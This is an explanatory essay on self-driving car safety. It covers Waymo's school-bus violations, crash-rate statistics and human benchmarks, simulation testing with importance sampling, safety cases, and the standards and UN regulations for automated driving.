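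The features had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. They appear to be a preference that engineers designed, while the new predictions probably came from a neural network, given how Waymo describes its system. The fault came from combining the two, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo fixed it by making the car prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. A check on distances alone, like Mobileye's, would not have caught the fault.

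Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so this is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true number of violations was higher, since Austin alone had recorded 19 by 20 November.

Five of these came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Some of the cars may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while students travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

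### After the fix

Austin's count rose by five over the next eight weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is slower than the earlier average of 1.5 a week, but the eight weeks included the winter holidays, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The software had detected its own uncertainty and chosen the safe action, but a human overruled it. A few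 weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the car and its remote staff used in such situations.

An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". All Waymo cars share a fault until engineers find and correct it, but a good correction then reaches the whole fleet within days.

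Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. This is strong evidence that there was another fault besides the one described in the recall filing, though it doesn't show how often the cars now fail. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't cite every violation.

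Waymo has had similar trouble elsewhere. In July 2026 it issued a recall over cars driving into motorway construction zones, sometimes because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports two more recalls in November, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for entering closed motorway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

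### Missed braking and false braking

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable. A car that checks for emergencies ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10 million wrongly reports an emergency, the car has a false alarm about every 280 hours. If a real emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours and the car detects them all, it has 3.6 false alarms for each real emergency.

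Even then, braking for every alarm is right if a missed emergency does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false stop. A missed emergency may kill someone, while a false stop is usually harmless, though a driver behind may hit the car. If the software were worse and gave a false alarm every hour, there would be 1,000 for each real emergency, and it would be far less clear whether the car should brake for every alarm. A developer with software that poor could justify holding back the brakes only if a human were reliably ready to take over.

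Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms that last for only one or two checks. Two more checks take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres. Uber's car travelled about 20 metres during its one-second delay. Waiting doesn't help with lasting errors, such as a shadow that the software consistently mistakes for an obstacle.

A car can also start braking moderately while it checks. At 3 metres per second squared, a one-second false alarm slows the car by 11 km/h, which a driver behind can normally handle. In Tempe, when its classification of Herzberg kept changing, the software could have started slowing the car several seconds before the emergency. It already had a suitable action available, but it treated each new classification as certain.

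### More actions or fewer?

A larger set of actions would have helped Uber's car in the last 1.2 seconds. Full braking without the jerk limit might have saved Herzberg and would at least have made the impact much less severe. But allowing harder braking makes each false alarm more dangerous, so better prediction would have been more valuable.

Cruise's car could already have stayed where it was, so adding options would not have helped, but removing some would have. After hitting a person, the car could be forbidden to move until a human had checked underneath it. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking an ambulance, and it could be deadly on a railway crossing, so it would need exceptions. A remote assistant could decide on these, but the wrong answer in Austin shows that a human can also decide wrongly.

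For school buses, engineers could mask every action that moves the car forward while the stop arm is out. This would have prevented the violations in which the software detected that the bus was still loading, but it would not have helped on 12 January, when the car could not determine on its own whether the signals were active. The mask would also need exceptions, for example when a police officer waves the car past, and Waymo's November recall shows that its cars don't always respond correctly to police signals.

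Waymo has so far dealt with closed motorway lanes by taking its cars off motorways. This avoids the problem without restricting what the cars may do on other roads, but Waymo will have to solve it before the cars can return to motorways.

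## Showing safety by miles driven and by simulated rare events

A tester could have found Waymo's school-bus fault in advance only by trying the new prediction method while the car was stopped for a school bus. Ten seconds of driving allows roughly 10^196 possible sequences of controls, and the right choice among them depends on the arrangement of other road users, so nobody can test every plan in every situation. Developers instead test a sample of driving, on the road or in simulation, and estimate statistically how often the car fails.

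### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how large a sample of road driving has to be. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. The distance has to be so long that a car as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

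1. The human rate gives F = 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109.
2. The condition is (1 − F)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

Driving this far without a death is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurs, the fleet has to drive about 435 million miles in total to show the same thing.

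Even a fleet with a true death rate 80 per cent below the human rate could fail this test. It would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 45 per cent chance of at least one. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate accurately, or to show a modest improvement on the human rate.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
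| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the same rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the developer accepts a one in five chance of missing a real improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving can't establish safety before release, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now covers that distance far faster, but it does so by carrying passengers. Most of its evidence therefore comes after release, when passengers and other road users already bear the risk.

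### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in its five main cities. The human totals in the first three rows below were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
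|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crashes, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crashes with no other road user | 72 | 2 | 97% |

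Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's true average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent if the human estimate is right.

Waymo's peer-reviewed research used the same approach on fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. At junctions, it found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer airbag deployments (76 to 98 per cent).

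The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

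Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. The smaller improvement is unsurprising, because a planner has little influence over the driver behind a car stopped at a light.

Comparing the mix of crash types requires no mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) makes this comparison for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, four fifths of them Waymo's. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. A language model assigned the crash types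 and agreed with the official records in only 74 per cent of the cases Jang could check, but the rear-end result uses the official records directly.

### Disputes over the benchmark

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what changes when they join today's traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

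In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore probably explains little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the figure they used.

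Even the average crash rate is hard to calculate. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes, which multiplies its figure by about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

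The choice of benchmark changes the size of the advantage. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while the results of Teoh and colleagues imply 76 per cent fewer. For police-reportable crashes of all severities, they found a reduction of only 35 per cent in the city. Across all cities, however, the two methods give similar reductions in injury crashes, 82 and 81 per cent, so the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

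### Roads, empty cars and deaths

Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo, like Teoh and colleagues, leaves motorways out of the human figures, which makes the comparison fairer but means it doesn't cover how the cars perform on motorways. Even with motorways excluded, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but the available mileage data don't allow a full adjustment for speed limits or time of day.

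Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang found that 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human ones. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Waymo has a good answer to this, which is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

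Deaths are harder to assess. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate equivalent to 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none a third of the time.

Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six fatal crashes. Waymo could claim a lower rate at 95 per cent confidence only if it had no more than one. It includes deaths in its count of serious crashes and doesn't report them separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. Waymo has almost reached the RAND threshold of 275 million miles, but reaching it would not be enough to show a lower rate, because the threshold requires zero deaths and uses a national rate that includes motorcycles, trucks and motorways.

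### Which software drove the miles?

The RAND calculation assumes that the probability of failure stays constant, but every software update can change it. If a fleet drove 200 million miles without a death and then received a new planner, those miles would provide no direct evidence about the new planner. They would still be some indirect evidence if the update were small, but engineers would have to judge how much weight to give them, and a small change can have a large effect. An update in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, so no earlier record could have revealed it.

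Each software update builds up its own safety record slowly. Waymo's total stood at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet added about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. A version of the software that ran for eight weeks would cover 31 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, it would have 21 injury crashes and, on average, only a third of a serious crash. If the update made injury crashes 50 per cent more frequent, there would be about 31, which engineers might just notice. If it tripled the rate of serious crashes, the average would rise to one, but there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none before the next version replaced it.

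Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. It says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, that most of its miles are recent, and that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but that record is much weaker evidence of how safe the next update will be, which Waymo tests separately before release. The record does give some indirect support to those tests, since a release process that often let dangerous versions through would probably have produced a worse average by now.

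### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for customers' cars that use Full Self-Driving under a driver's supervision, and its executives have called such cars ten times safer than human-driven ones. In a letter to the federal regulator from June 2026, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, Senators Markey and Blumenthal draw on a Reuters investigation to list several problems with these comparisons:

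- Tesla counted its own crashes with airbag deployments but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder.
- It compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counts a crash only if the software was active within the last five seconds, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- Its data arrive over the car's own connection, which a severe crash can destroy.

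The first two choices favour Tesla, and the other two can hide crashes. These figures also measure the software and a human supervisor together, so they can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a closer match for Waymo's. They began carrying passengers in June 2025 with human safety monitors on board and had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 800,000 miles driven, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. It concluded that this was four times the rate for human drivers by Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, and eight times the rate by a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

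The factor of eight is almost certainly too high. The federal estimate appears to divide the number of crashes by the miles all vehicles drove. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so this understates how often an individual vehicle is in a crash. Waymo's explanation of this mistake gives 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one for every 304,000 miles. On that basis, Tesla's rate would be about five times the human one. Even this compares every crash Tesla had to report with only the human crashes reported to police.

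Crash severity matters too. Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the crashes, but later released them for all 17 it had reported by March 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most were not the software's fault, though some were concerning. The newsletter EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 miles per hour and reports that in several cases another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. But the safety monitors may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

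EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two incidents from mid-June to mid-July 2026, both involving stationary cars without a monitor. This is mildly encouraging, but one month of reports means little without the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Until Tesla publishes its own, nobody outside the company can tell whether its robotaxis are safer than Waymo's or than human drivers.

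### Making rare events common

Simulation can provide evidence about dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. One method is to reconstruct real accidents. When Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But such a test includes only situations in which humans failed, and a driverless car may fail in others. It also can't produce a crash rate, because it doesn't include ordinary driving.

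*Importance sampling* can produce one. The tester makes dangerous behaviour by the simulated traffic much more frequent than it really is, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If x_i is everything the other road users do in run i, the estimated probability of a crash is

P = (1 / n) × Σ c_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where n is the number of runs and c_i is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of x_i is p(x_i) in real traffic and q(x_i) in the test.

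Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 5 per cent of these cases and never otherwise. The true probability of a crash is then 5 in a million, so ordinary simulation would need 200,000 runs on average to produce one. The tester instead makes the other car cut in half the time:

1. In 1,000 runs, there are about 500 cut-ins and 25 crashes.
2. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
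3. The estimate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 5 in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to be equally precise, 5,000 times as many.

Real traffic involves a long series of choices, and the weight of a run is the product of p / q over all of them. If the tester doubled the probability of a dangerous action at a hundred choices, a run in which all hundred actions happened would have a weight of about 10^−30. Other runs would count far more, and a few of them could determine the whole estimate. The tester therefore has to change the probabilities rarely, at moments when it makes a difference.

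In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to adjust the behaviour of simulated cars. The cars normally behave as recorded drivers do, but at critical moments the network determines how much to increase the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

Ordinary reinforcement learning performs poorly on this task because of the curse of rarity, which Liu and Feng had described a year earlier. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from moments that affect safety. Gigaflow filters out uninformative steps in self-play training for a similar purpose.

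The researchers also drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer surrounded it with simulated traffic. They reported that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. If the same speed-up applied to deaths, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. It may not apply, because deaths depend on the details of an impact as well as on whether one happens.

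### The tester's own action space

The tester has the same problem as the planner, on a larger scale. If ten surrounding cars each choose from the grid of 91 actions, there are 91^10, or about 4 × 10^19, combinations at a single instant. One car would have to make ten choices in a row to have that many possible plans. The tester has to find the few combinations that cause a crash and that real drivers could plausibly produce.

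Concentrating on a few critical moments makes the search manageable, but the tester can miss dangers that it hasn't learned to create. Suppose that in the earlier example a motorcyclist also falls in front of the car in one run out of 100,000, and the car always hits the motorcyclist. The true probability of a crash is then 15 in a million. If the tester makes only cut-ins more frequent and each test has 1,000 runs, 99 out of 100 tests will contain no fallen motorcyclist. Their estimates will be around 5 in a million, a third of the true figure. The error would not be visible in the results, because the 25 crashes from cut-ins make the estimate look precise.

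The estimate also depends on how accurately the traffic model represents real driving. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the first example is twice the estimate, however many runs the tester makes. The model learns from recordings, which contain few examples of each rare event, so its rates for those events can be unreliable.

Later simulators are meant to cover more kinds of danger. TeraSim, open-source traffic simulation software released by University of Michigan researchers in 2025, is designed both to discover unknown failures and to estimate crash rates. In 2026 Waymo described using closed-loop simulation for events such as a vehicle cutting across three motorway lanes. Engineers can correct the failures they discover without knowing the crash rate, but to estimate that rate they also need to know how often each situation occurs. OpenLongTail,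 for instance, found collision figures of about 60 per cent for the Alpamayo models in selected rare scenes, which can't be converted into crashes per mile.

Simulation has a clear advantage when software changes often, because a developer can repeat the whole test on every new version before any car uses it. The tester may have to change too, since the manoeuvres that exposed the old planner's weaknesses might not expose the new one's.

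## Safety cases and rules for learned planners

Crash records describe software that has already driven, and simulations cover only the dangers testers have managed to create. Developers can combine both with other evidence to decide whether a new version is ready, using a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk on this city's streets". Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test, a proof or a record. They also have to explain why the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

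### One claim about a pedestrian crossing

One branch of such an argument might end in the claim that "the planner does not choose an unsafe manoeuvre at an unsignalled crossing within its permitted area". An unsignalled crossing is a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights. The engineers first have to define "unsafe". Suppose they call a manoeuvre unsafe if it would cause the car to hit a pedestrian, make a pedestrian jump aside, or leave the car unable to stop for someone likely to step out. The permitted area in this example is mapped city streets with a speed limit of 40 km/h.

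| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Gap left by a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car knows where every crossing is | Surveys, checks against city records | Small if the locations come from a map |
| 2. It detects everyone near the crossing from at least 21 metres away | Detection tests in all permitted light and weather | People who look unlike those in the training data |
| 3. It predicts who is likely to step out | Predictions compared with what recorded pedestrians did | Behaviour that is rare in the recordings |
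| 4. A safe manoeuvre is always available | A check of the action space at every permitted speed | A planner that generates its plans has no list to check |
| 5. The planner chooses a safe manoeuvre | Encounters in simulation, on test tracks and on roads | Success in tested scenes doesn't prove success in others |
| 6. A separate program stops unsafe choices | Proof of its formulas, tests with deliberately bad plans | It may share the planner's perception errors |
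| 7. All of this remains true after an update | Repeated tests, monitoring on the road | Retraining can change behaviour in any situation |

The 21 metres in the second sub-claim follow from the assumptions used for Mobileye's formula. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres during a response time of half a second and then takes 15.4 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. If someone might step out when the car is closer than 21 metres, the car has to slow down in advance, so the third sub-claim is also necessary. IEEE 2846 can help with that sub-claim, since it covers what a car should assume about other people.

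The fifth sub-claim is the hardest to support. If a hand-written planner has to stop whenever anyone is within two metres of the crossing, an engineer can show from the code that the rule covers every person the car detects there. A network contains no such rule to read, so each test provides direct evidence about only one scene. If the tests are a fair sample, 3,000 encounters without an unsafe choice show with 95 per cent confidence that the planner chooses unsafely in fewer than about one in 1,000 encounters. A fleet with 50,000 such encounters a day could still make up to 50 unsafe choices daily. Reducing that limit to one every 200 days would take 30 million encounters without a failure. A simulator can provide that many, but the simulated encounters also have to resemble what happens at real crossings.

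Good evidence for the second sub-claim can't replace evidence for the fifth. For example, Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning usually included an inserted pedestrian, but its plans often didn't slow the car enough. A single overall score can hide this difference, but the table has a separate row for each ability.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Waymo, 2022) describes one kind of test that could support the fifth sub-claim. Another road user does something surprising, and the software has to respond urgently. Testers compare its response with that of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. This is a tougher standard than the average driver, but the result still depends on which surprises the testers include.

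Developers can also rely more on the sixth sub-claim, since a simple checker is easier to verify. But if the checker uses the planner's list of objects, both depend on the second sub-claim.

### Restricting where the car may drive

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to operate. The draft United Nations rules require a manufacturer to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

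Suppose a developer distinguishes six types of road, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four speed ranges, which give 360 combinations. If the developer allows only two types of road, two kinds of weather and two speed ranges, but all three levels of light, 24 combinations remain. The safety case doesn't have to cover situations that arise in the 336 excluded combinations.

A lower speed limit also makes the remaining situations easier. Under the same assumptions as at the crossing, a car needs 132 metres to stop from 110 km/h, six times as far as from 40 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect hazards much further away and plan further ahead. In 2022 Waymo's ODD for its ride service excluded motorways and car parks.

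An ODD can't restrict what people do inside it. Waymo's cars met school buses on ordinary streets, and Elaine Herzberg was crossing an ordinary road. Conditions can also change during a trip. If fog forms and the ODD excludes it, the car has to detect the fog and reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop in a safe place. Finding that place is another planning problem, and the safety case also needs evidence that the car can do it.

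The ODD also determines which human drivers make a fair comparison. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the European Union's 2022 rules on automated driving tie the criteria for acceptable risk to the ODD, while an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping does not.

### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, has required a safety case since its first edition in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes in areas that include machine learning, prediction and planning, and developers must address each one or justify leaving it out. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark. An assessor independent of the development team reviews the safety case. Developers must also choose what to measure once the cars are on the road, so that they can detect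 wrong assumptions in the safety case.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, which concerns dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. Uber's crash is a good example, because the software worked as written when it discarded Herzberg's past positions and held back the brakes. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make known hazardous situations acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding unreasonable risk as a principle common to SOTIF and ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in a car's electronics.

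Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 sets a size for the action space, so a planner could meet both with twelve actions or with infinitely many. But both standards indirectly affect which actions it needs. Under UL 4600, a developer has to argue that the planner behaves acceptably throughout the ODD, which is difficult if the planner can't brake hard. Under ISO 21448, the lack of emergency braking in GPUDrive's grid of 91 actions would be a flaw in the specification if a real car used that grid. To find such gaps under either standard, someone has to think of a situation that needs the missing action.

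### Waymo's twelve release criteria

In June 2025 Waymo published twelve criteria that it uses to decide whether a release is safe to deploy. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles. Together, they are meant to establish that:

- the system meets its stated requirements
- it performs well for the intended service and location
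- Waymo has reduced the known risks
- monitoring is in place to catch new ones.

Waymo considers no single measure sufficient, so it uses both numerical and non-numerical evidence. A steering committee and a safety board judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance. Waymo also uses the criteria in its wider safety case. Crash data collected after release show whether the predictions were right.

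Because Waymo published its criteria, outsiders can criticise the process, but they can't check a particular decision. Waymo's post doesn't give the targets or the results for any release, and the people who approve releases work for the company. Two months after publishing the criteria, Waymo released the prediction method that led to the school-bus violations. The criteria didn't keep this serious fault from being released, though they may have stopped worse releases.

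### United Nations Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global framework for automated driving, which consists of two texts with similar technical content. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as EU members and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

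As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

A manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and creates no unreasonable risk. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, and the two law firms' accounts of the drafts describe the main requirements:

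- **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence, and the authority reviews them.
- **Audits.** The manufacturer needs a safety management system covering development through to use on the road, with regular independent audits. Authorities also check whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- **Tests.** The evidence has to combine simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can demand further tests.
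- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer has to monitor the cars, record safety data and report serious events.

For the crossing, an authority could ask how the manufacturer arrived at the 21 metres, then order a track test with a dummy stepping out at dusk. The rules set no numerical thresholds, so the authority would have no fixed limit on how often the planner is allowed to fail. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

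Some of the qualitative requirements concern the choice of manoeuvre. The draft that Sidley quotes required a system to "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it couldn't avoid. Uber's 2018 software would have failed this requirement, because in an emergency it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely.

The drafters also had to decide who counts as a road user. In May 2026 a representative of the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the relevant scenarios.

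The rules allow neural networks but restrict when they can learn. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* says that a system can't rely on "self-modifying, real-time learning", so the planner can't retrain itself while driving. A UN working document separate from the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs to be verified and assessed again. This addresses the seventh sub-claim for the crossing, but engineers still have to decide which tests a new version needs. The fifth sub-claim remains just as hard to support, because a fixed network can still fail in untested scenes.

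China specifies more of what a car must be able to do. Its mandatory standard GB 44721, published in July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If a driver fails to take over when needed, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. These requirements set a minimum action space. But a preference for the roadside needs exceptions, because Cruise's car further injured the woman under it by pulling over.

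The UN rules will also change. The drafting group has requested a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Self-certification and the Tesla investigations

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal standard covers how an automated system drives, so this certification doesn't cover the planner. NHTSA can investigate once the cars are on the road and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft and noted that a country can decline to adopt the final text if it explains why.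 Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN rules into its own. The UN's "competent and careful" standard doesn't meet the federal requirement that vehicle standards be specific and objective.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is an example of a system investigated after release. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, over traffic violations such as running red lights and driving against traffic. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

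The second investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, which can end without action or lead to a deeper engineering analysis. Opening one therefore doesn't establish a defect. Tesla updated its software in the same week, so the agency was soon examining behaviour that newer versions might not share. The case was still controversial eleven months later, when Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reviewed it.

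NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. By June 2026 it had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Teslas with driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The latest concerned a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. A month later, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. According to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the NTSB confirmed that this had overridden Full Self-Driving, and NHTSA was still investigating. Investigators could use the car's data to correct an early impression that the software was to blame.

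Adopting the UN rules would not have required a safety-case review for these Teslas. Regulation 185 covers systems that do all the driving within their ODD, but Full Self-Driving in customers' cars requires constant supervision, so it falls under separate rules. Regulation 185 would cover a driverless robotaxi in a country that applies it.

### Can a safety case become paperwork?

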